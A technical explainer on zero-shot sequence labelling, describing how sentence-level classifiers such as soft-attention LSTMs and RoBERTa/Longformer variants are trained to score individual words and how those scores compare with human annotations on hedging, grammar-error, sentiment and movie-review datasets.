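# Finding word-level evidence in classifiers trained only on sentence labels, and scoring it against human annotations

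## The task and the data it is tested on

Zero-shot sequence labelling is the task of finding the words in a text that have some property, using a model trained only on sentence labels. *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers* (Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2021) gives an example from a biology paper, a sentence about immune cells that includes the words "Th17 cell may not be correct, as there seems to be further complexity". Linguists marked "may" and "seems" as hedges, the words scientists use when they don't want to commit themselves to a claim. Because the sentence contains a hedge, its label is "uncertain". The model trains on thousands of sentences labelled "uncertain" or "factual", with no information about individual words, and then has to pick out the hedges. Its choices are then scored against the linguists' marks.

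Rei and Søgaard (2018) set out the task in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, where "zero-shot" means that the model trains on labelled sentences but no labelled words. Their practical motive was that labelling individual words is slow and expensive, and has to be repeated for every new task, subject area and language. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, suggests using the model's word labels as a first draft for human annotators to refine. This saves money only if sentence labels are quick to get, which Schmaltz assumes and leaves for later work to test. The usual datasets can't test this assumption either, because the sentence labels in the hedging and grammar data are derived from word labels, so the words had to be annotated first. The cost argument looks strongest for long documents, where Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*,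 call labelling words by hand prohibitively expensive.

Rei and Søgaard also wanted to check what a classifier has learned. Researchers had been displaying the weights a network gives to words, but mostly for a handful of examples, which they judged by eye. When annotators have marked every word of a test set, researchers can instead score the weights against those marks. The score measures plausibility (agreement with human annotators), not faithfulness (accuracy about what the model used).

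A classifier here is a model that sorts sentences into two classes. A sentence or word is "positive" if it belongs to the class one is looking for. When the task is to find errors, for example, an ungrammatical sentence is positive, and so is a misspelt word in it. Recent classifiers read text as tokens, which are often fragments of words, but annotators mark whole words, so the fragments' scores have to be merged into one score per word. Bujel and colleagues (2021) take the highest score, while Schmaltz takes the average. Many of the classifiers use attention, which gives each token a weight that controls how much it contributes to the representation of the sentence. Rei and Søgaard's soft-attention model uses such weights as word scores.

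A threshold then turns scores into labels. One of the 2021 models gives "may" and "seems" 0.99 each and "correct" 0.03, so a threshold of 0.5 labels all three correctly. The model also gives "not" 0.94, so the same threshold labels that word incorrectly. Researchers fit the model on a training set, choose its settings on a development set, and report results on a separate test set. In the strict version of the task, researchers look at no word-level annotations before the test.

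### The link between sentence and word labels

Sentence labels are only useful for finding words if some rule connects the two. The rule is that a sentence is positive exactly when at least one of its words is. Write *t*ᵢ for the label of the *i*-th word, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not, and *y* for the label of the sentence. Then

*y* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

Under this rule, a negative sentence of 25 words gives all 25 the label 0, but a positive sentence of the same length only guarantees that at least one word has the label 1. A model can still learn which words are positive by comparing many sentences. If "cell" appears in uncertain and factual sentences alike, and "may" almost only in the uncertain ones, then "may" is more likely to be the word that signals uncertainty. Rei and Søgaard add the constraint that the words of a sentence are never all positive, and build both ideas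 into their model's training.

For hedges, the rule is true by definition. In *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*, Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) had annotators mark the hedge cues, then counted a sentence as uncertain if it contained at least one cue and as factual if it contained none. Similarly, a sentence counts as grammatically incorrect if it contains at least one error. When the error is a missing word, there is no word to mark, so Rei and Yannakoudakis (2016), in *Compositional Sequence Labeling Models for Error Detection in Learner Writing*, mark the next word, reasoning that it is correct in itself but wrong in that position. The rule therefore still holds for missing words. Volodina, Bryant and colleagues (2023), in *MultiGED-2023 shared task at NLP4CALL*, follow the same convention and illustrate it with a learner's "I show last nigt". Here "nigt" is marked for its spelling, and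 "show" is marked because something like "saw the" is missing before it.

The rule does not hold for sentiment. *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (Nakov, Kozareva and colleagues, 2019) describes Twitter data in which annotators judged phrases and whole tweets separately. If a tweet had both a positive and a negative side, the stronger one decided its label. Rei and Søgaard cite a tweet about Dallas and the Super Bowl in which annotators marked "have" and "SuperBowl" as positive, since hosting the game is good for a city, and "ain't winning" as negative. They labelled the whole tweet negative. A model that looks for positive sentiment therefore trains on this tweet as an example of text without any, even though it contains positive words. Similarly, a model that looks for negative sentiment trains on a cheerful tweet as an example of text without any, even if the tweet includes a complaint.

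Rei and Søgaard saw a related failure in their own results. When they ran one sentence through their models for hedges, errors, negative sentiment and positive sentiment, the positive-sentiment model put a high weight on "disappointing". They noticed the same in other examples. Their explanation is that the model attends to negative words because they make a positive label unlikely. That seems right, though they did not test it. A high word score can therefore show that a word matters for the decision without showing that the word is positive. Part of the problem is that Rei and Søgaard turned data with three classes (positive, negative and neutral) into two yes-or-no tasks, so "no" in the positive task covers both negative and neutral tweets.

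### The datasets

The datasets differ most in their base rate, the share of words that are positive in the human annotation. A trivial labeller's precision, the share of the words it marks that are positive, reveals the base rate. A labeller that marks every word has a precision equal to the base rate, while the precision of one that marks words by coin toss equals the base rate on average, so it gives an estimate.

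| Dataset | Positive words | Training | Development | Test | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2010 | hedge cues in biology papers | 14,541 sentences | 10% of training | 5,003 sentences | 0.83% |
| FCE | errors in exam essays | 28,731 sentences | 2,222 sentences | 2,720 sentences | 15.2% |
| BEA 2019 | errors in learner and native essays | 34,308 sentences | 10% of training | 4,384 sentences | 10.05% |
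| SemEval 2013 | positive or negative phrases in tweets | 9,728 tweets | 1,654 tweets | 3,814 tweets | – |
| Movie reviews | evidence for a positive or a negative verdict | 1,200 reviews | 299 reviews | 300 reviews | 3.7% (positive), 4.2% (negative) |

A random guess hits an error in FCE about once in seven tries and a hedge cue in CoNLL 2010 about once in 120.

CoNLL 2010 is named after a conference on language learning by computer, which ran a competition on hedging that year. The competition also had a part on Wikipedia, but the zero-shot work uses the biology papers. Two linguists marked the cues independently, and a chief annotator settled their differences. Typical cues are "may", "suggest", "likely" and, less obviously, "or". The linguists were told to mark the smallest unit that expresses the hedge, which is usually one word. Farkas and colleagues give the example "raises the question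 of", which is marked as a whole because neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative alone. Other cues come in separated parts, such as "either … or". Only 790 of the test sentences, about 16%, are uncertain, which partly explains the tiny base rate. If those sentences were as long as the rest, about one word in twenty in them would be a cue. This is probably the easiest of the datasets for a method that finds words, since the typical cues are common words that recur and memorising them can be enough to find some of the cues.

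FCE stands for First Certificate in English, an upper-intermediate exam for learners of English. The annotators marked spans of text that contained errors, sorted the errors into 77 types and wrote corrections. Rei and Yannakoudakis converted these annotations into word labels by marking every word inside a span as incorrect, except that they treated missing words differently. About 68% of the test sentences contain an error, based on the score Schmaltz reports for a baseline that labels every sentence incorrect. Most FCE sentences are therefore positive, unlike those in the hedging data. This leaves fewer error-free sentences to learn from, and those are the sentences where the sentence label determines the label of every word.

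The proportion of words labelled as errors in FCE also depends on how the annotations are converted into word labels. Volodina and colleagues made new labels from a later release of the same essays, marking a word as an error if it has a correction or follows a gap. This marked 9.6% of words as errors. They counted over the whole collection and not just the test set, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that scores on one version of FCE should not be compared with scores on the other.

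Rei and Yannakoudakis also report how far two annotators agreed when marking errors in another set of learner essays. One marked 2,992 words and the other 4,199, and they agreed on only 1,800. If FCE is similar, a labeller can differ from the gold annotation quite often and still mark something a competent reader would object to.

BEA 2019 comes from a competition on correcting grammar, which Bryant, Felice and colleagues describe in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. Most of its texts are letters, stories and essays that students around the world submitted to Write & Improve, a website that gives feedback on English. The rest are essays by British and American undergraduates. The organisers kept the answers to the official test set private, so Bujel and colleagues tested their 2021 models on the official development set and held out a tenth of the training data for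 development. As a result, more than a fifth of their test sentences (998 of 4,384) come from the native speakers' essays, which are absent from the training data. Punctuation makes up 19% of the corrections in these test texts, compared with 10% in FCE, and spotting misspellings adds less to a method's score than it does on FCE.

SemEval 2013 was a competition on the meaning of text, and its Twitter data is the only one of these collections to rely on crowd workers. Nakov and colleagues gathered tweets about popular topics and kept those with at least one word that a sentiment dictionary rated as clearly positive or negative. Five workers then marked the phrases in each tweet that convey an opinion and gave the tweet an overall label. Two thirds of the workers had to agree on a word for it to count, but the tweet's label needed only a majority. This is another way the word and tweet labels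 can fail to match, because workers can agree that a tweet is positive but mark different words, so that no word counts. The training data has 5,895 positive and 3,131 negative phrases, and its tweets average about 25 words. Phrases vary in length, so these counts don't give a base rate. The sizes in the table are for tweets with an overall label. The sets with phrase marks only partly overlap with them, because the organisers dropped tweets on which the workers disagreed separately for each level.

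The movie reviews are much longer, averaging 686 words, and 73% of them exceed the 512-token limit of many standard classifiers. Human annotators marked the passages that support each reviewer's verdict. In 2023, Bujel and colleagues made two versions, one with the evidence for positive verdicts and one with the evidence for negative verdicts. Half the reviews in each version therefore have no marked words. This is why the base rate is about 4%, although by their count evidence makes up 8% of the text, presumably in the reviews that have any. The link between the levels holds here because of how they built the versions. A hostile review may well praise the lead actor, but none of its words count as evidence in the positive version, so a model that picks out the praise would be penalized.

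The 2023 work also reuses FCE and BEA 2019, but as whole essays. Essays by weak writers are now the positive class and essays by stronger writers are the negative class, with grammatical errors as the evidence. The rule no longer holds, since a good essay can also contain an error. Scores from this version measure something different from the sentence-level scores on the same texts.

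## Training a classifier whose attention scores each word

Rei and Søgaard's 2018 soft-attention model scores each word with the number it uses to compute that word's attention weight. It is hard to make these scores work as yes-or-no labels for words. The scores stopped working that way when researchers moved to larger classifiers and longer texts, so they developed several later versions of the model.

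### From words to a sentence label

The model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Part of the vector comes from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. The model computes the rest from the word's letters, which helps with misspellings and rare words.

Two networks then read the sentence, one from left to right and the other from right to left. Each is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that reads one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. At the *i*-th word, the model combines the two summaries into a vector, *h*ᵢ, which mainly describes that word but also reflects the words around it. Context matters because the same word can be an error in one sentence and correct in another.

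A small network turns each *h*ᵢ into a raw attention value *r*ᵢ, which can be any real number. In machine translation, attention depends on the part of the translation that the model has already produced. A sentence classifier has no such outside input, so the small network applies the same learned test to every word. Rei and Søgaard also tried computing attention from a second set of word vectors, but this did no better in their development experiments and needed more parameters.

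The rest of the calculation has four steps:

1. A sigmoid function squeezes the raw value into a score between 0 and 1: *s*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*r*ᵢ)). This is the word's token score.
2. The model divides each score by the sum of all the scores in the sentence: *a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ). The resulting weights add up to 1, so that long sentences don't get larger vectors than short ones.
3. It uses the weights to average the word vectors into a sentence vector: *c* = *a*₁*h*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ.
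4. A final small network turns *c* into a prediction *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* is above 0.5, the model labels the sentence positive.

In the invented sentence "Cells may divide twice", "may" might score 0.9 and the other three words 0.3 each. The scores add up to 1.8, so "may" gets a weight of 0.50 in the sentence vector and each of the others gets 0.17. To label the words, the model marks those whose scores from step 1 are above 0.5, which here is only "may".

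### Why the scores come from a sigmoid

Most attention layers skip the sigmoid and use a softmax, which goes straight from raw values to weights:

*a*ᵢ = e^(*r*ᵢ) / (e^(*r*₁) + … + e^(*r*ₙ)).

Softmax weights also add up to 1, but there is no separate score behind them, so if one word's weight goes up, the others' must go down. The exponential function also exaggerates differences, so one word often gets most of the weight. Rei and Søgaard point out that this suits translation, where a word in one language often corresponds to a single word in the other. But a sentence can contain several hedges or none.

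Suppose that in "Cells may possibly divide" the two hedges, "may" and "possibly", each have a raw value of 2 and the other two words each have −2. Softmax gives each hedge a weight of 0.49, so neither reaches 0.5, even though the raw values separate the hedges from the other words. With three equally strong hedges, none could get more than a third. The sigmoid gives each hedge 0.88 and each of the other words 0.12, however many hedges there are.

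Sentences without hedges are a bigger problem. If all four words have a raw value of −2, softmax gives each of them 0.25, and it does the same if they all have a raw value of 2. The sigmoid scores are 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Softmax weights therefore show which words matter most within a sentence but not whether any of them matter much. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, since the right threshold would depend on the sentence's length and number of positive words.

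The same thing happens in real models. In 2021, Bujel and colleagues examined softmax attention inside a transformer. One of their examples, a factual sentence about immune cells and allergic diseases, contains no hedge, but the word "shown" got 0.67 of the attention. They suspect this is because the weights must add up to 1, so some words get weight even when none signals a hedge. A model with sigmoid scores gave every word in that sentence a score that rounds to 0.00.

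Rei and Søgaard call 0.5 the sigmoid's "natural" decision boundary because it is the midpoint of the range and corresponds to a raw value of zero. But the sigmoid alone doesn't guarantee that 0.5 separates positive words from negative ones. In the example above, "may" scores 0.9 and the others 0.3. If the scores were 0.3 and 0.1 instead, the weights, sentence vector and prediction would be the same, because dividing by the sum cancels any common factor. The second set puts every word below the boundary, but training only on sentence labels doesn't favor either set, so Rei and Søgaard add two losses to set the level of the scores.

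### The three losses

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Rei and Søgaard combine three losses. As before, *y* is the sentence label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

- The sentence loss, (*p* − *y*)², is small when the prediction matches the sentence label.
- The minimum loss, (min *s*ᵢ)², pushes the lowest score in the sentence towards 0.
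- The maximum loss, (max *s*ᵢ − *y*)², pushes the highest score towards the sentence label.

The total is the sentence loss plus γ times the sum of the other two, where γ is 0.01. For "Cells may divide twice", suppose that the model predicts *p* = 0.8. The losses then depend on whether the sentence carries the label "uncertain" or "factual":

| Loss | If the label is "uncertain" (*y* = 1) | If the label is "factual" (*y* = 0) |
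|---|---|---|
| Sentence | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.3² = 0.09 |
| Maximum | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Total | 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.041 | 0.64 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.649 |

If the sentence is uncertain, the maximum loss pushes the score for "may" from 0.9 towards 1, and the minimum loss pushes one of the words at 0.3 towards 0. Neither loss directly pushes the scores of the other two words, which is reasonable because the label doesn't show whether they are hedges.

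If the sentence is factual, the maximum loss lowers the score of "may". Once that score drops below 0.3, some other word has the highest score, and training lowers that one instead. The maximum loss reaches zero only when every word scores 0, which matches the rule from the previous section. The minimum loss reflects the added constraint that a sentence's words are never all positive. It contributes little for factual sentences, since the maximum loss already lowers all the scores.

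The two extra losses use no data beyond the sentence labels, but they do assume something about how words and sentences relate. Rei and Søgaard write that the losses give the model no additional information and only move the scores into a range that suits yes-or-no labels. In a follow-up paper, *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), they concede that these assumptions are "not always true". In the sentiment tweets, for example, the maximum loss can push down the scores of words that annotators marked as positive. The losses also conflict on a one-word positive sentence such as "Perhaps", because its only word has both the lowest and the highest score. One loss pulls that score towards 0 and the other towards 1, and their sum is smallest at 0.5. This should rarely matter in practice.

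The follow-up also adds a loss that compares each word's score with a human label, for cases where some word labels are available, which makes the model supervised. For the 2018 zero-shot model, Rei and Søgaard used sentence labels even to decide when to stop training. They stopped when sentence-level performance on the development set had not improved for seven passes through the training data.

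### Attention that spreads over the whole sentence

By 2021, transformers had replaced LSTMs as the standard text classifiers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. Bujel and colleagues put the soft-attention layer on top of RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on large amounts of text. Classifiers based on RoBERTa usually classify a text from the vector of a special token at its start. Bujel and colleagues ignored that token and averaged the vectors of all the tokens, as in the LSTM model. They also kept the minimum and maximum losses but raised γ to 0.1.

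The resulting model classified sentences well but was nearly useless for finding hedges. These are some of its scores for the sentence about Th17 cells from the previous section, next to those of the repaired model described below:

| Word | Soft attention | Weighted soft attention |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| clear | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| that | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| cell | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| **may** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
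| not | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| correct | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| **seems** | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| to | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| full stop | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The full sentence has 36 words and punctuation marks. Soft attention gives 35 of them 0.99, and only the full stop gets 0.00.

Bujel and colleagues explain this by the way transformers mix information between words. The vectors pass through a dozen transformer layers before they reach the soft-attention layer. By then, the vector for "cell" may indicate that the sentence contains a hedge, and so may the vectors for "It" and "clear". If all the vectors do, any weighted average of them is enough to classify the sentence, and the sentence loss does not favor putting more weight on "may". An LSTM also mixes information between words, so the difference is one of degree. But an LSTM passes it along word by word, whereas a transformer connects distant words directly in every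 layer.

The two extra losses don't prevent this, because the minimum loss requires only one low score, which the full stop provides, and the maximum loss requires only one high score, and 35 words have one. The minimum loss is therefore 0 and the maximum loss is 0.0001. In the factual sentence about allergic diseases, every word scored 0.00, which also satisfies both losses. In these two examples, the word scores do little more than repeat the sentence label.

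Bujel and colleagues' explanation fits the pattern of scores, but they didn't test it directly, for example by measuring how much information each vector contains about the rest of the sentence. They also suggest that hedges with separated parts, such as "either … or", led the model to spread its attention further. This was probably a smaller factor, since most of the cues in that dataset are single words.

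Token F1 fell most on the hedging data, from about 72% with the LSTM to about 8% with the transformer. The transformer scored higher than the LSTM on the two grammar datasets, although it also spread its attention there. In a learner's sentence about "shutel buses", every word scored between 0.52 and 0.98, and the full stop again scored 0.00. Errors are far more common than hedges, so marking almost every word lowers F1 less on the grammar data.

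### Raising the scores to a power

The repair is a small change to the second step of the calculation. Before dividing by the sum, the model raises each score to a power β:

*a*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ^β / (*s*₁^β + … + *s*ₙ^β).

With β = 1 this is the original soft attention. Larger values shift weight towards the words that already score highest. For "Cells may divide twice", with scores of 0.9 for "may" and 0.3 for the others, the weights are:

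| β | Weight of "may" | Weight of each other word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Bujel and colleagues call this weighted soft attention and chose β = 2 after trying values from 1 to 4 on development sets.

The power affects only the weights. The model still labels words by comparing their original scores with a threshold of 0.5. Raising equal scores to a power also leaves the weights equal, so 36 words that each score 0.99 get the same weight whatever β is. The change therefore can't fix a trained model whose attention has already spread, and has to work during training. Presumably it magnifies small differences. If one word scores 10% higher than another, it gets 10% more weight at β = 1 but 21% more at β = 2. A word that is slightly more useful for the decision then has more influence on the prediction, so training should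 push its score up more strongly.

In the Th17 sentence, the repaired model scores every word below 0.25 except the two hedges and "not". The improvement is less clear on grammar. In the sentence about "shutel buses", the scores are now mostly low in the first half and high in the second half, which contains the misspellings "shutel" (0.88) and "efect" (0.95). But the model also gives 0.91 to "they" and 0.90 to "are", so its scores locate the errors only roughly. A misspelling affects only one word, so this suggests the encoder's mixing still blurs the scores at the higher power.

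Another option is to penalise spread-out attention during training. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) proposes such a sparsity penalty, along with methods that add partial or full supervision of the attention.

Another approach is to stop the words from mixing in the first place. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022) does this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In its example, the premise is that a man in a black wetsuit is walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The model divides the hypothesis into short spans, such as "in a wetsuit" and "carrying a surfboard", and reads the premise with one span at a time while hiding the others.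 The vector for "in a wetsuit" therefore can't contain anything about the surfboard. The model also considers some longer spans made by joining neighbours, since a phrase's meaning sometimes depends on the words next to it.

The model then gives each span two sigmoid scores, one for contradicting the premise and one for being neutral, meaning that the premise neither supports nor contradicts it. Training uses the same maximum loss as Rei and Søgaard's model. The sentence label depends entirely on the spans with a score above 0.5. If any span contradicts the premise, so does the hypothesis. If none does but at least one is neutral, the hypothesis is neutral. Otherwise, it follows from the premise. This gives a stronger guarantee than soft attention, because a span with no score above 0.5 can't have caused the decision. However, the model has to run once for every span and can't identify evidence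 smaller than a span.

Stacey and colleagues don't use contradictory hypotheses to train the scores for neutral spans, because a contradictory hypothesis may or may not contain neutral spans as well. A similar approach might help with the sentiment tweets, where a negative label doesn't rule out positive words.

### Long documents

Transformers such as RoBERTa can process only about 512 tokens at once, because the computation needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length. In 2023, Bujel and colleagues therefore attached weighted soft attention to Longformer, a transformer that handles longer texts by comparing each token with only some of the others. The model classified movie reviews well, but most of its token scores were close to 1.

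They traced this to the minimum and maximum losses, which act on only two tokens per document in each pass through the training data. The models trained for 20 passes, so these losses could reach at most 40 tokens per document, or about 6% of a 686-word review. Bujel and colleagues measured an average of 5%. In a 25-word sentence, 20 passes are enough to reach every word.

Every token contributes to the average, so the document loss affects every token's score. But when 686 words have similar scores, each has only about 0.15% of the weight, so changing one score hardly affects the prediction. Bujel and colleagues suspect that most scores therefore stay close to their initial values. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of an untrained sigmoid layer usually start near 0.5 and these ended up near 1.

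This failure is worse than the one on the hedging data, where the scores followed the sentence label. One review calls a film "one of the most ludicrously conceived efforts in recent history". A model trained to find evidence for positive verdicts should give every word in that sentence a score near 0, but the Longformer model gave almost all of them 0.99 or more.

#### A loss that reaches every token

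Ranked soft attention adds a loss that covers the whole document. The model sorts the tokens by score and splits them into the top *k*% and the rest. Training then pushes the top group towards the document label and the rest towards 0:

*L*ranked = average of (*s*ᵢ − *y*)² over the top *k*% + average of *s*ᵢ² over the rest.

Suppose a document has ten tokens and *k* is 20. Two tokens score 0.9 and 0.7, and the other eight score 0.5. If the document is positive, the top group's loss is (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05 and the loss for the rest is 0.25, for a total of 0.30. Training raises the two highest scores and lowers the other eight. If the document is negative, the top group's loss is (0.81 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.65 and the loss for the rest is still 0.25, for a total of 0.90, and training lowers all ten scores.

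Because each group has its own average, the small group counts as much as the large one. In the movie reviews, where evidence makes up about 8% of the text, a token in the top group counts about eleven times as much as a token in the rest. With a single average over all tokens, the model could get a low loss by scoring every token near 0.

The ranked loss treats exactly *k*% of every positive document as evidence, whereas the minimum and maximum losses leave the amount open. Bujel and colleagues set *k* from the share of evidence in each dataset. If a reviewer states their opinion in a single sentence, the loss will also raise the scores of unrelated words. The model's own scores determine which tokens belong in the top group. Early in training that selection is close to a guess, and the loss then reinforces it. The main correction comes from negative documents, where the loss lowers the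 score of any high-scoring token, so words that are common in both kinds of document should eventually drop out of the top group.

Weighted soft attention found over 90% of the evidence in the movie reviews, but only because it marked nearly every word as evidence. Ranked soft attention with Longformer found roughly a quarter of the evidence, with at least three times the precision. All its scores in the "ludicrously conceived" sentence round to 0.00.

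#### Reading one sentence at a time

Compositional soft attention, the other model from 2023, changes the encoder. It encodes each sentence of the document separately with RoBERTa, then joins all the token vectors and applies ranked soft attention to the whole document. It was the best method on the movie reviews by a wide margin, and it trained faster than the Longformer models. On the essays it did about as well as ranked soft attention with Longformer.

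Bujel and colleagues think it works because RoBERTa learns meaningful scores within each sentence, whereas Longformer focuses on connections across the document. The spreading problem suggests a related reason. When the encoder reads each sentence separately, a token's vector contains no information from the other sentences. A sentence about the plot can't pick up the reviewer's verdict from elsewhere in the review, so the model has to put weight on the sentences that express it.

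However, information still mixes between tokens within a sentence. In one positive review, the model scores every word above 0.5 in a sentence praising a Jet Li film for its fight scenes. Bujel and colleagues note that the words the annotators marked rank higher than the others, so the model ordered the words correctly but scored the unmarked ones too high. In another review, the model gives 0.99 to "corny" and "concoctions" but only 0.01 to "dumb", which is in the same phrase.

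Reading sentences separately also makes document classification worse. On the FCE essays, document-level F1 was about 81%, compared with 89% for the Longformer models, perhaps because judging an essay depends partly on how its sentences fit together. The method still has to hold all the token vectors in memory, so it cannot process very long documents.

In *MIL-BERT*, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026) avoid the memory limit by selecting excerpts instead of words. Their model cuts a document into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, and bases its decision on the highest-scoring excerpt for each class. It first scores all the excerpts without storing the intermediate results needed for training, then reprocesses only the selected ones and stores those results. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected excerpts, not the length of the text, and the model can learn from collections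 of nearly a million tokens.

The scores carried over to smaller units with varying success. Cadigan and colleagues trained the model to recognise the political bias of news outlets and then tested it on individual articles. Its F1, averaged over the three classes, was 0.87 for outlets but only 0.39 for articles. One possible reason is that training used only the most extreme excerpts from each outlet, which did little to make the scores of ordinary articles accurate. The maximum loss has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Cadigan and colleagues also need a separate post-hoc attribution method to find the important words within an excerpt.

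### Models from 2025 and 2026

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, keep the idea of one transformer that classifies a text and scores its tokens, but their scores play no part in the classification. The model makes its decision from the special token at the start, like an ordinary classifier, and produces a separate set of token scores for each class. Training then tests whether those scores pick out the right words:

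1. The model makes two altered copies of the text. In one, it fades out the words with low scores by blending their input vectors with a blank one. In the other, it fades out the words with high scores.
2. It classifies both copies.
3. Training adjusts the scores so that the copy with the high-scoring words still gets the right label, while the probability of that label falls to a low level for the other copy.

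Training on the altered copies changes only the scores, so the classifier doesn't learn to classify those copies any better. This prevents the scores from signaling the label through an odd choice of words that the classifier learns to recognize.

This design deals with spreading more directly than a higher power does, because the model fades words out before the first layer can mix information between them. If "cell" scores 0.99 and "may" scores 0, the altered copy contains "cell" but no information about "may", and the classifier will probably misclassify it. In soft attention, the vector for "cell" could have carried that information. A model that gives every word a high score would still pass the test, so Brinner and Zarrieß add a penalty for selecting too much.

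They also change how the model computes each score. They report that a separate sigmoid for each token often fails to pick out long passages, even with a penalty for scores that jump up and down. They instead give each word a strength *w* and a width σ, and the word adds *w* × e^(−*d*²/σ) to the raw value of a word *d* places away. A word with a strength of 4 and a width of 4 adds 4 to its own raw value, 3.1 to its neighbours', 1.5 to those two places away and 0.4 to those three places away. The model then applies the sigmoid to each word's total. This suits movie reviews, where annotators mark whole phrases and sentences, but would probably be a poor choice for hedges, which are usually single words.

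On the movie reviews, the method agreed with the annotators slightly better than any other method Brinner and Zarrieß tried that doesn't use word labels. They tested on more extensive annotations than Bujel and colleagues did, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

Similar ideas have been applied to hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make. In *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) train a small network, HaMI, on the vectors that a language model computes while it writes an answer. They label only whether the whole answer is right or wrong. HaMI scores every token and averages the highest scores, using one token plus about a tenth of the answer's length (two tokens for a ten-token answer). Training raises this average for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones, while a second loss keeps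 the scores of neighbouring tokens similar.

HaMI resembles ranked soft attention, except that it doesn't push the remaining tokens of a wrong answer towards 0. That makes sense for a detector that only has to judge whole answers, which is all that Niu and colleagues tested. They didn't compare the token scores with human marks, so we don't know how often the highest-scoring tokens are the false ones. HaMI also shows signs of spreading. Niu and colleagues note that the selected tokens can lie anywhere near the actual answer. In one of their tests, using only the last token worked almost as well as selecting tokens (0.890 against 0.897, where 1 is perfect). The last token is rarely the false one, but its vector can contain information about everything before it.

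Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, argue that a detector like HaMI is limited because it scores tokens one by one and can't combine different clues from different tokens. Their network computes many features for each token, keeps the highest value of each feature across the whole answer, and scores the answer once from those values. They also show mathematically why averaging makes sparse evidence hard to learn from. If each feature is active on only 5% of the tokens, the training signal is at least 20 times stronger with the maximum than with the average, provided that the token with the maximum also has the largest vector among the active ones. Soft attention is close to averaging when its scores are nearly equal, so the same dilution probably contributed to the trouble with long documents. Their network matches HaMI at detecting wrong answers in a fraction of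 the running time, but it doesn't score each token, so finding out which words mattered would require tracing each feature back to the token that supplied it.

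## Classifiers that pool or select words before deciding

With soft attention, every word contributes to the decision. Two other designs discard most of the text first. Max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature, so a word affects the decision only if it supplies one of those values. Select-then-classify models pass only some of the words to the classifier. Both designs show which words the classifier used, but neither does much to make the classifier use every word that an annotator would mark.

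### Tracing a decision back through the maximum

A convolutional classifier passes a set of small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sentence. A filter of width three computes a number for every run of three neighbouring words. The network replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps only each filter's highest number. The final layer multiplies each of these numbers by two weights, one for each class, then adds up the products for each class plus a constant called the bias. The classifier predicts the class with the higher total.

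Schmaltz turns this classifier into a word labeller without changing how it trains. Each product in the final layer comes from one filter, and the filter's highest number comes from one place in the sentence. The method therefore works backwards:

1. For each filter, find the position where it gave its highest number.
2. Credit the filter's two products to every word that it covered at that position.
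3. For each word, add up the credits for the positive class and add that class's bias. Do the same for the negative class. The word is positive if its positive sum is higher.

Suppose a hedge classifier with three filters of width one takes "Cells may divide twice" as input. Its bias is −0.1 for the positive class and 0.1 for the negative class.

| Filter | Strongest word | Highest number | Positive weight | Negative weight | Positive product | Negative product |
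|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | may | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | may | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | twice | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

With the biases, the sentence gets 2.1 for the positive class and 0.5 for the negative class, so the model labels it uncertain. The words get these sums:

| Word | Positive sum | Negative sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | −0.1 | 0.1 | negative |
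| may | 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.4 | −1.0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.7 | positive |
| divide | −0.1 | 0.1 | negative |
| twice | −0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4 | 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 | negative |

No filter chose "Cells" or "divide", so their sums contain only the biases, and all such words get the same label. If training had made the positive bias the larger one, the method would have marked them all as hedges.

The biases cause another problem because the sentence total includes them once, but every word's sum includes them in full. Suppose they favour the negative class by 0.5, and three words each favour the positive class by 0.4. The sentence is positive, since 3 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, but each word comes out negative, since 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The model's own labels therefore don't always follow the rule that a positive sentence contains at least one positive word. Schmaltz offers an optional extra round of training that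 uses versions of the minimum and maximum losses to push the word sums towards satisfying this rule.

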